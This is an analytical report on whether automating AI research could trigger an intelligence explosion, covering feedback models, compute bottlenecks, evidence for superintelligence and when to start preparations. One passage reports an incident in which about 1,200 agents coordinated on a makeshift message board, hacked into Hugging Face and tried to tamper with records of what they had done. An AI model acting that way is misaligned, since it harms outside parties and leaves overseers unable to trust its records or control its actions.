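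In the model, the strength of a path is the product of the strengths of its arrows. Suppose 1% better algorithms raise AI capability by 0.5%, and 1% more capability makes researchers discover improvements 0.8% faster. That path has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Better algorithms might also help researchers directly, by giving them more to build on, with a strength of 0.3. The two paths add up to 0.7. Progress sustains its own acceleration only if the total exceeds 1, so in this case it would slow down unless someone supplied more people or chips. One weak arrow weakens its whole path, but another path can still bring the total above 1.

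Their estimate for AI uses three quantities:

- The return to research, which corresponds to r, is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.
- Algorithms that are 1% more efficient raise a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. This figure comes from the relation between models' scores and the computing power used to train them.
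- The effect of a more capable model on research effort is unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

A model that is one point better on the index would need to raise research effort by about 15% to lead to another one-point gain. With that much more effort, researchers eventually make algorithms about 15% more efficient, which adds roughly one point.

Cunningham and colleagues then make a rough estimate of the actual effect. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. In the later Anthropic survey about Mythos Preview, staff estimated a fourfold gain. Spread over 16 points, that is 9% per point, compounded, which is well short of 15%.

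The fourfold figure is probably too high, and it describes people's own output, whereas research also depends on computing power. Correcting either problem would lower the 9%. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and the latest models have probably added more per point than the early ones. Roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points would have reached the threshold. Anthropic staff claimed a 12-fold gain in autumn 2026, but they were using a more capable model, so that gain is spread over more points.

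The threshold is just as uncertain. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below their rough estimate of the actual effect. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

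Ramez Naam thinks the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain acceleration. In Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, a gap that large would mean that the true gain over those 16 points was only a factor of 1.3 to 1.6, rather than 4. That is plausible, since METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7, although over a shorter period. The loop is probably still too weak, but the available figures are too poor to show whether it is close.

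Even if the loop crossed the threshold, it might not stay above it. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", because AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose two processes each use half of the computing power in training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Training then needs only 55% as much computing power, so it is about 1.8 times as efficient. Further work on the same process cannot bring the overall gain above 2 times. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can only double in speed.

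One METR experiment suggests how soon a spurt of progress could end. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first but made almost no further progress after spending a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agents' results come from a single run, so they only hint that AI systems run out of easy improvements sooner than people do.

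### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and automating research wouldn't supply more chips. If every useful idea needs a large experiment, a million extra automated researchers could spend most of their time waiting. But good researchers can save computing power by designing smaller experiments or dropping bad ideas early.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can replace computing power. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and they estimated how strongly companies responded by using more of it per employee. This measure is called the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra labour can largely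 make up for scarce computing power, but if it is below 1, a shortage of either input eventually limits research.

The first model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means AI researchers could make a lot of progress without more chips. The second, in which useful experiments must grow along with the largest models, gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more thinking adds nothing without more experiments.

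Under the first model, whether progress explodes depends on r. Under the second, progress explodes only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without help from AI.

We can't tell from the data which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no records of how much computing power companies used for research, so they assumed it was always one-third of the amount used for training. The assumption matters most in the second model, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant. If that number actually changed over the decade, the estimate could be badly wrong.

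The middle case, with an elasticity of exactly 1, is the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each input counts according to its weight. Ho and Whitfill give labour one-third of the weight, so they divide all their estimates of r by three. This lowers the central values from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. Of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models still extends above 1, to 1.07.

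Even a strict limit on computing power could leave room for a large speed-up. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a case in which the two inputs are mildly complementary. Call the current amounts of computing power and labour K = 1 and L = 1, and give them equal weight. Research speed is then

(½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

with ρ (rho) at −0.2, which corresponds to an elasticity of 0.83. If L becomes infinite while K stays at 1, the second term vanishes and the speed rises to (½)^(−5) = 32. Davidson accordingly puts the limit at about 30 times today's pace.

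That limit depends heavily on the weights and on ρ. If computing power has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, unlimited labour would speed up research by a factor of only 7.6. With equal weights and ρ at −1, it would only double the speed. So even if computing power is a bottleneck, ruling out a dramatic acceleration requires an estimate of how severe the bottleneck is.

The best reply to the bottleneck argument is that researchers already use small models to predict how much larger ones will behave, and better AI researchers might learn to do so with even smaller ones. However, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes University of Chicago research that found that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing power to find and validate. Ho and Whitfill suggest that a company could test this directly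 by giving teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing what they discover.

A similar limit may apply to using discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability until the available training runs are too small to benefit from further improvements, and the company has to buy more chips. But they point out that companies have been looking for algorithms that work at large scale because their computing power kept growing. If their computing power were fixed, companies would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do.

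Computing power is also unlikely to stay fixed. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and better AI brings in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. This wider loop is slower than the software loop because factories and data centres take years to build, but it could keep progress accelerating even if better software alone could not.

### Tasks that resist automation

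If AI systems cannot do some part of the research, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up. Automating 90% of the work can make research at most ten times as fast.

But this limit rises as automation spreads. Automating 99% of the work instead of 90% raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. If the human share of the work halved every year, the maximum would double every year, and research could keep accelerating even though people still did some of it. Chan and colleagues cite a model by Davidson, Halperin and others in which sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research can in principle set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks.

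That result is about a mathematical model, and there is hardly any data on which tasks will take longest to automate. Research taste is the obvious candidate, and if progress on it stalls, the limit will stay where it is.

### Research that has to happen in order

Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so a larger workforce can't make all of them at once. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones's model puts no limit on parallel work. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress within minutes. That is absurd, because researchers have to learn from one experiment before designing the next.

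In an alternative model by the economist Phil Trammell, the effect of research labour depends on how good the software already is. A sudden large increase in the number of AI researchers produces only a limited jump, and software has to improve before the extra labour can achieve more. Trammell's model avoids the absurd result, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

AI researchers could get around part of this limit by working faster as well as in greater numbers. A system that thinks 30 times as fast as a person can reason through a sequence of steps in a thirtieth of the time, but it still has to wait for experiments between the steps.

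Ord studies the longest of these waits, which is the time one round of improvement takes. He calls this the generation time. In the growth model, every small improvement immediately helps produce the next. In practice, a company has to train an improved system before using it for research, and large training runs can take three months or more.

He shows how much this matters by comparing continuous growth with growth in separate rounds. Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A². In continuous time, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If A instead grows by A² once per round, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. That is much faster than exponential growth, but A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of rounds fit into any period. It could become infinite in a finite time only if the length of the rounds shrank towards zero quickly enough.

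A minimum round length therefore rules out a literal infinity, but it still allows extremely fast growth. If the company in the 17-month example could put better AI researchers to work only every three months, progress would reach ten times today's pace after a little over two years instead of 17 months, which would give planners more time, but not much more.

Companies can also shorten the rounds by training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by giving it better tools within days. More efficient training would let them reach a given capability sooner. Nobody knows how much these methods can shorten the rounds.

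### Data

AI companies have relied heavily on internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present pace of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that outperform them.

Cunningham and colleagues mention researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most of what looks like progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of training text. If he is right, part of the past growth in software quality was a one-time gain from cleaning up data. Ho and Whitfill think experiments on this would be especially valuable, because if most gains come from data, an explosion could be less likely.

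Reinforcement learning offers a way around the data shortage in coding, maths and much of AI research, because models learn from their own attempts instead of human examples. A lack of data is therefore less likely to stop the software loop than to slow progress in fields such as biology, where testing an idea may require a slow and costly experiment.

### A large speed-up with r below 1

The value of r determines how the growth rate changes after full automation, but not how much research speeds up when automation arrives. That initial speedup could be very large.

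Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models process) a day, and AI agents have used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a researcher a working day. This implies 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands of human researchers. Running 20 million AI researchers would leave no computing power for customers, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. But even a small fraction of the total would give OpenAI far more research labour than it has now.

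Suppose effective research labour rises only 100-fold, λ is 0.5 and r is 0.7. The pace of software progress jumps tenfold, because 100^0.5 = 10, so a doubling of software quality that used to take 4.5 months takes two weeks. Since r is below 1, each later doubling takes about 16% longer than the one before, and the pace returns to its original level after roughly two years. But in the first year software quality doubles 11 times, which would have taken more than four years at the old pace.

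A shortage of computing power would shrink the jump. If computing power gets two-thirds of the weight in Davidson's formula, 100 times as much labour makes research only about three times as fast. Companies also seem to be automating their research gradually, which would spread the jump out over time.

Chan and colleagues say that a software-driven intelligence explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration. This example meets that requirement if the jump itself counts as a short period of such acceleration, in which each more capable model takes over more of the research and so speeds up work on the next. This feedback loop then weakens when little research is left to automate.

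In August 2025, forecasters thought even a smaller speed-up was unlikely. In a METR study that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the median expert gave a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Those forecasts are probably too low now, because they predate METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled in speed. The case for a temporary speed-up is much stronger than the case for a self-sustaining explosion, because a temporary speed-up needs only a large increase in research labour and enough computing power to use it.

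## Whether progress in research tools is a sign of superintelligence

Even a large and lasting speed-up in AI research would not settle the fifth claim in the chain, that gains in AI research carry over to nearly all other cognitive work. Someone can accept every measurement of coding agents and still conclude only that machines have become very good at coding. Probability theory has a simple rule for how far this evidence should change anyone's view of superintelligence.

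### When a result counts as a sign

A result is a sign that superintelligence is near only if it is likelier to occur when superintelligence is near than when it isn't. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule uses this ratio to update a belief expressed as odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a planner thinks superintelligence has a 20% chance of arriving within ten years. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. A result that is three times as likely if superintelligence is near as if it is not raises the odds to 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75/1.75, or 43%. A result that is only 1.2 times as likely raises the odds to 0.3 and the probability to 23%. The second result could be just as impressive as the first, but it changes the planner's estimate less because it was almost as likely to happen if superintelligence is not near.

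A planner can easily count the same evidence twice. Three independent results with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise the planner's probability from 20% to 30%. But the share of code that Claude writes, the amount of code each Anthropic engineer merges and the hours that agents work at OpenAI all rose mainly because coding agents improved. If the planner already knows that coding agents improved, the second and third figures add little.

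The rule also applies to results that fail to appear, so a planner who would raise their estimate if a result appeared also has to lower it if the result doesn't appear in time. Suppose some result has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2027 if superintelligence is near and a 20% chance if it isn't. Seeing it would raise the planner's probability that superintelligence is near from 20% to 43%, and not seeing it would lower that probability to 11%.

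### Results that both sides expected

By this test, the best-known figures of 2026 are weak evidence. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said that AI writing more code shows that the technology is helpful, not that it has made "a great leap". People who think AI will remain a powerful tool also expected it to write most code by now, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

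Company forecasts are also weak evidence, because a company can have commercial reasons to make them whether or not they are true. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, calls his forecast of AI research with no human involvement "reluctant" and says such research would lead into a future that is nearly impossible to forecast. He may well be sincere, but Scientific American points out that Anthropic published its report on self-improvement days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public.

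METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before is more informative, because many sceptics had expected steadier progress. But it concerns well-specified tasks, so it is better evidence that progress is accelerating than that it is broad. A likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 2 seems reasonable, which would raise the planner's probability from 20% to between 23% and 33%.

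Some results support the sceptics. The researchers who wrote two unpublished papers rejected the agents' attempts at the same questions, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both failures are more likely if superintelligence is far off, but probably only slightly, because models can fail at a task one year and do it well the next.

### Copies of an automated researcher

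People who expect superintelligence soon base their view less on any single result than on what would happen if AI could do research at an expert level. A company with such an AI could run as many copies as its chips allowed. On this basis, Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone could run 2 million to 200 million AI researchers.

The estimate assumes that running costs stay near today's and takes the number of tokens in a researcher's day of work from RE-Bench. A day of real research may need far more or far fewer tokens than a benchmark run, so the estimate allows for a tenfold error in either direction. The agents in those runs also used 2024 models, which scored lower than human experts when both had eight hours.

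Anthropic's project on weak models supervising strong ones provides a rough check on the estimate. It spent $18,000 on 800 agent-hours, or $180 per agent for an eight-hour day. At that price, 20 million agents, the middle of the range, would cost $3.6 billion a day, which no company could pay. A budget of $10 billion a year would cover about 150,000. The $18,000 may include the agents' experiments as well as their thinking, and a good agent may do more than a person in eight hours. Still, the comparison suggests the estimate is too high for agents like the ones that outperformed specialists.

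The lower number is still many times the research staff of any AI company, and it would grow. Chan and colleagues cite a finding that the price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the ability. At the 9-fold rate, the same budget would pay for more than a million agents a year later. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicts that each leading company's effective workforce will reach the tens of thousands within a year or two, and later the hundreds of thousands.

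The estimate describes how fast events might move once an expert-level AI researcher existed. None of this is evidence that such a system is close, because the number of copies depends on chips and running costs, which would be about the same whether it was close or not.

Those copies would produce superintelligence only if they could also work on subjects other than AI. Anthropic expects their skills to transfer to the rest of science, though few other fields do as much of their work on computers or have results that are as easy to check. A company could test this claim by assigning several thousand agents to a field without automatic scoring, such as history or product design, and asking specialists in that field to judge the work without knowing who did it.

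### What the mathematics results show

Mathematics provides the best evidence that AI can surpass specialists outside software. Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark and consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

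The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026, Epoch corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems and reissued Tier 4 with 43 problems. That many errors could have lowered the early scores, but they can't account for a rise from 5% to nearly 98%.

These problems had known answers, but in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts of new mathematics written by an unreleased model, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For those, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim and judge whether the result matters. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so they remain unconfirmed until specialists check them.

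Few people in 2025 expected progress this fast, so it should shorten anyone's estimate of how long AI needs to master a field where results are easy to check. It is much weaker evidence about fields where checking is hard. Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles while progress stays slow in messier work. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, say that AI could become superhuman in mathematics and cyber operations long before it is superhuman in general. It would be more telling if a model posed questions that mathematicians chose to spend years on, because no program can score how interesting a question is.

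### Milestones that people read as general

Experts have mistaken narrow success for general ability before. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess.

AutoML, the use of automatic search to find better model designs and settings, is a closer parallel from within AI research. In *Lossy self-improvement*, a March 2026 essay in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert recalls the excitement about AutoML during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022. He writes that it was supposed to transform his job but never did.

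Deep Blue and AutoML were each built for one purpose, whereas the same language model can write code, prove theorems and pass law exams. This makes chess a poor guide to what comes next. But a model can pass an exam and still be far from able to do the job. Reed (2026) notes in *The Goodhart Singularity* that models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to practising law.

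### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues include this worry in their model of feedback by distinguishing narrow from broad capabilities. In the model, only narrow capability, the kind that helps improve algorithms, feeds back into research, so research can accelerate while broad capability does not.

As before, algorithms improve at an accelerating rate if the total strength of the feedback, F, is above 1. For broad capability to accelerate as well, the condition is

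F + s > 1

Here s measures how the effect of better algorithms on broad capability changes as algorithms improve. If each 1% improvement in algorithms always raises broad capability by the same percentage, s is zero and both kinds of capability accelerate together. If that effect shrinks by 0.3% for each 1% improvement, s is −0.3. In that case, if F were 1.2, research would keep speeding up, but progress in broad capability would slow down because F + s would be 0.9.

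Nobody has measured s for broad capability. For scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the corresponding number seems close to zero, because scores have risen in a nearly straight line as effective compute grew by many orders of magnitude. This is mildly encouraging for people who expect general gains, but the index is made of benchmarks, most of which test checkable work.

Reed gives reasons to think s is negative. He argues that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that AI companies lack the material for practising most jobs. Code is an exception because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself, while the text from most other jobs is only commentary. A model that has read a great deal of strategy advice for the board game Dominion can write convincingly about the game without being able to win it. No public archive records, step by step, how people raised money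 for a company or negotiated with an armed group.

He also considers three ways around the shortage:

- Algorithms that learn from fewer examples would not help when there are no relevant examples at all.
- Simulations need someone to define success correctly, and AI systems cannot do that for a skill they don't yet understand. In a market, the information may not even exist until customers have seen a product and decided whether to buy it.
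- AI researchers might invent a way for models to learn on the job, as people do. But to tell a good method from a bad one, they would need a varied set of real problems to test it on.

His third answer is the least convincing. A data centre can hold thousands of games, simulated businesses and programming projects, and nobody knows how much variety is enough. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system trying to raise its benchmark scores might discover such a method, after which narrow progress would quickly broaden. AI companies are also not isolated in the way Reed imagines, because millions of people already give their models real work. Reed's argument therefore supports a delay better than it supports a permanent limit, and he says he doesn't think superintelligence is impossible.

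The way companies train models gives Reed's argument some support. He cites Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI companies and describes each one as a week of an engineer's work to fix one observed failure. If skill spread easily from one task to another, companies would need fewer of these individual fixes. A company could measure directly how well skill spreads by keeping all practice material for one profession out of training for several generations of models. If the models improved at that profession nearly as fast as at others, Reed would be wrong about how much practice matters.

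### Research judgement

Anthropic concedes that choosing goals is still a human strength, and calls it "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and model designs can produce that ability. But it argues that AI may acquire the ability later, as it did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. It also argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired it, because each researcher could direct far more work.

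The second reply is a good argument about the speed of research, but it doesn't support the case for superintelligence, because a system that depends on people to decide what is worth doing has not surpassed them in nearly all cognitive work. That case therefore depends on the first reply being right.

So far the evidence on taste is mixed. Claude's suggestions improved in cases where researchers had taken a wrong turn, but were usually worse than the researchers' own choices where those choices had been strong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a large study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, but also four attempts at autonomous research in which AI showed weaknesses in both taste and execution. An idea can sound good to a reviewer and still produce nothing useful, so ratings given before anyone has tried the idea are poor evidence of taste.

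A laboratory could run a better test within a year or two. Senior researchers and AI systems would each propose projects, the laboratory would choose which to run by lottery, and judges would later score the results without knowing who had proposed them. If the AI proposals did as well as the researchers', that would be much stronger evidence than another coding record, because people who think AI will remain a tool do not expect that result.

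### Reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* (2026) that reliability has lagged behind capability. Small error rates matter more as tasks get longer. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step project without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, the figure is 90%.

Optimists reply that agents don't need to get every step right if they notice their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of its errors performs like one that errs on 0.1%. Correcting errors works well in programming, where tests expose many of them, but less well when mistakes look like successes, as flawed experiments often do.

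AI can also be dangerous without being reliable. Chan and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI in which about 1,200 agents were supposed to complete cyber tests separately. Instead, the agents coordinated on a makeshift message board, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. These actions took considerable skill, even though they made the agents very unreliable workers.

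If reliability is catching up, the gap between time horizons at different success rates should shrink. The 50% horizon was about 5 times the 80% horizon for GPT-5, about 10 times for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 4 times for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are too uncertain to show a trend. If the gap shrank steadily over several generations, the objection would be much weaker.

The AI researcher François Chollet uses a broader measure, which is whether AI can do a complete job. Thompson, a journalist who contrasts the two sides of the debate, quotes him as saying that AI still cannot perform any job from 2022 "end-to-end", not even translation or customer support. This standard is demanding because an AI system might do 95% of a job for years before it could do all of it. Chollet's measure is therefore a late signal, but a change in it would be hard to explain away.

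### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

Lambert accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects basic model research to become automated, but he doubts that this will lead to a takeoff. A takeoff would require AI to keep improving itself, with each round bringing larger gains than the last and no efficiency lost along the way. He expects efficiency losses at every stage, so he predicts progress closer to linear than exponential.

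Some of the losses arise because only narrow work can be automated. Agents are good at raising one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in post-training lies in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance without making the model worse elsewhere.

He also doubts that huge numbers of agents can work together usefully, which directly challenges the workforce estimate. Copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, but few people can keep 30 or 40 usefully occupied, and hardly anyone could think of 300 good tasks a day. Finally, people will continue to decide who gets the chips. Companies let agents run small optimisations, but Lambert thinks they are unlikely to let AI systems use billions of dollars of computing power unsupervised.

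The limit on supervision would disappear if agents could choose good tasks for themselves, so that part of his argument again depends on research judgement. A company could make its agents less alike by training them differently. An easy way to measure how much their sameness matters is to give the same open problem to 10, 100 and 1,000 agents. A large workforce would be very valuable if ten times as many agents consistently made progress about three times as fast. If progress were only 1.2 times as fast, most of the millions of researchers in Chan and colleagues' estimate would be redundant.

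METR's November findings at Anthropic count somewhat against the prediction of near-linear progress, although a single step up to a faster but steady pace would still fit it. Lambert also concedes that AI might still become a drop-in replacement for most remote workers, which would be a very broad capability. His disagreement with people who expect superintelligence is therefore more about speed than about how far AI can go.

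### "AI as Normal Technology"

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject more of this view. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint work, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early adoption and society's slower adaptation. He stresses the "big gap between models and products" and says that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product is useful. As an example, in remarks quoted by the technology publisher O'Reilly, he says that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users had been using the advanced reasoning models on a given day.

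Slow adoption might have no bearing on superintelligence, since a system could far exceed human ability while most businesses ignored it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also think that slow adoption holds back invention. They describe AI as climbing a "ladder of generality". According to a review in the online journal Jotwell, that climb depends on slow, messy changes across society that buying more chips can't speed up. Narayanan doesn't expect recursive self-improvement to be an exception. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, says the two also consider superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

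*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict "speed limits" constrain its progress. AI companies' behaviour supports the first point. Anthropic handed most of its coding to Claude in little more than a year, and a company trying to automate its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to adopt AI.

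Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that AI will never be easier to adopt than it is at a software company. The question is then whether AI in other fields becomes widely used or highly capable first. If a new model could do most of an insurance underwriter's job before any insurer had used AI for it, learning through adoption could not be the limit they think it is. They would be right if AI kept becoming capable in each field only after years of use there, and planners would then have early warning of superintelligence.

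### LeCun on language models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He has long argued that learning to predict text does not teach a system enough about the physical world to foresee the effects of its actions and plan accordingly. If he is right, language models could keep setting records in coding and mathematics without getting much closer to superintelligence.

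Later systems have weakened the simplest version of this argument. Companies now train models by trial and error as well as on text, and the models can plan well enough to complete software tasks that take people many hours. Robotics may show whether LeCun's objection holds in the physical world, which is a harder test. He would have difficulty explaining an agent that could walk into an unfamiliar workshop and repair a machine it had never seen.

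LeCun's objection also applies to only one kind of AI. If language models become good enough at research, they might design the different kind of system he thinks is necessary. Lambert doubts this because he expects automated research to be very good at improving existing methods and poor at finding new ones. An AI system that invented a replacement for the transformer, without people telling it where to look, would be strong evidence against Lambert's view. If the replacement could also learn unfamiliar work as quickly as a person does, that would be a far better sign of superintelligence than any coding or mathematics score.

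## Deciding when preparation is worth its cost

Some preparations for superintelligence take years to complete, so a planner can't wait for the argument about it to end. To decide whether to start one this year, the planner needs to estimate how likely superintelligence is to arrive in the one year when the preparation would be finished if it started now but unfinished if it started a year later. The decision doesn't require a verdict on all five claims.

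### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a measure takes L years to build. Delaying the start by a year matters only if superintelligence arrives between L and L + 1 years from now, because before then the measure won't be ready even if work starts now, and after then it will be ready despite the delay.

Call the probability of arrival in that interval p, the loss that the measure would prevent D, and the amount that waiting saves W. Starting now is better than starting next year when

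p × D > W

Suppose a measure takes three years to build and would prevent a loss of 100, and delaying the start by a year saves 2, with both amounts in the same unit, such as billions of dollars. The delay would leave the fourth year unprotected. If superintelligence has a 5% chance of arriving that year, the expected loss from waiting is 5, which is more than the 2 saved, so the planner should start now. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is 1, and the planner should wait and reconsider next year. The break-even probability is 2%, where the expected loss equals the saving.

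Waiting can save money in more than one way. Suppose the measure costs 20. At an interest rate of 5%, putting off the spending for a year saves about 1. If there is also a 5% chance that the planner learns during that year that the measure is unnecessary, waiting saves about another 1 on average. The total saving from waiting, W, is then about 2.

D is the loss that the measure would prevent, which is usually far less than the whole loss. For example, if a disaster would cause a loss of 1,000 and an agency makes it ten percentage points less likely, the agency's D is 100. D is smaller still if someone else would have prevented the same loss anyway.

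The rule covers only timing, so a planner also has to decide whether the measure is worth building. A measure that costs 20 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth building only if there is more than a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive after the measure is ready and while it still works.

### Short forecasts and slow measures

A probability of superintelligence far too low to justify a pause in AI development can be more than enough to justify a less burdensome measure. If waiting a year to introduce a reporting rule saves only 0.1, the break-even probability falls from 2% to 0.1%. Someone who thinks superintelligence has a 1% chance of arriving in the relevant year should then support the rule, even though most people would call them a sceptic.

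Expecting superintelligence sooner doesn't strengthen the case for every measure, though. The table below uses three invented forecasts to show, for each lead time, the chance that superintelligence arrives in the year that matters.

| Lead time | Year that matters | Expects it in about 2 years | Expects it in about 8 years | Expects it in about 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | second | 35% | 4% | 0.5% |
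| 3 years | fourth | 8% | 9% | 1% |
| 6 years | seventh | 1% | 7% | 3% |

With D and W unchanged, a planner should start any measure whose figure is above 2%. Someone who expects superintelligence in two years should start the one-year and three-year measures but not the six-year one, which would almost always come too late. Someone who expects it in 25 years should start only the six-year measure, and so has a better reason to open a slow treaty negotiation than someone who expects it in two.

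A planner with a short forecast would do better to look for a faster version of the slow measure, such as a temporary order in place of a new law. Suppose that planner gives superintelligence an 8% chance of arriving in the fourth year, 4% in the fifth and 2% in the sixth. Having the measure ready after three years instead of six would cover all three of those years, a total chance of 14%, so with D at 100 the extra speed would be worth up to 14.

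Published forecasts range from 2027 to 2050, and many planners will have no good way to choose between them. If a planner gives the three forecasts in the table equal weight, the average chances for the three lead times are about 13%, 6% and 4%. All three are above 2%, so the planner should start all three measures. Not knowing when superintelligence will arrive is a reason to begin preparations with a range of lead times rather than to begin none.

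### Chan and colleagues' three priorities

Chan and colleagues want governments to prioritize finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer and constrain an intelligence explosion, and preparing society to adapt to one. Because progress during an explosion would be too fast for normal policymaking, they recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence emerges.

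Building a measure and using it can have very different costs, so a planner should apply the rule to each separately. The lead times below are rough guesses, since Chan and colleagues say only that some safeguards can take years.

| Measure | Lead time | Main cost | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans and war games | months | officials' time | nothing to reverse |
| Reporting to governments and auditors | about a year | staff time, risk to trade secrets | easy |
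| Inspectors inside companies | one to two years | salaries, wider access to secrets | fairly easy |
| Isolated networks for testing | one to three years | equipment, slower research | fairly easy |
| Tools for verifying a pause | several years | research funding | easy to leave unused |
| Medical countermeasures | several years | public money | useful in any case |
| Caps on how fast capabilities may rise | short, once someone can check compliance | lost benefits, lost lead, abuse of power | hard if a rival pulls ahead |

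The case for early preparation is clearest for measures that let outsiders see how AI companies use AI in their own research. Companies use their best systems internally before releasing them, so AI could take over most of the research before anyone outside noticed. According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover this internal use or don't specify which indicators companies must report. They also suggest placing independent auditors or supervisors inside companies, as the American regulators of nuclear power and national banks do.

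Better information also improves later decisions. For the three-year measure, suppose the chance of arrival in the fourth year is equally likely to be 9% or 1%. A planner who can't tell which is right uses the average, 5%, and starts, for an expected gain of 5 − 2 = 3. A planner with company data showing the true figure would start only if it were 9%, gaining 7 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 3.5 on average. The data is therefore worth 0.5 for this decision, and it would inform many others. Real data would be less decisive, so it would be worth less for each decision.

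Support for collecting such data extends well beyond people who expect an intelligence explosion. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers around the world, says that governments could greatly help research by getting frontier developers to report more. The recommendation doesn't depend on any date for superintelligence, though researchers naturally want more data.

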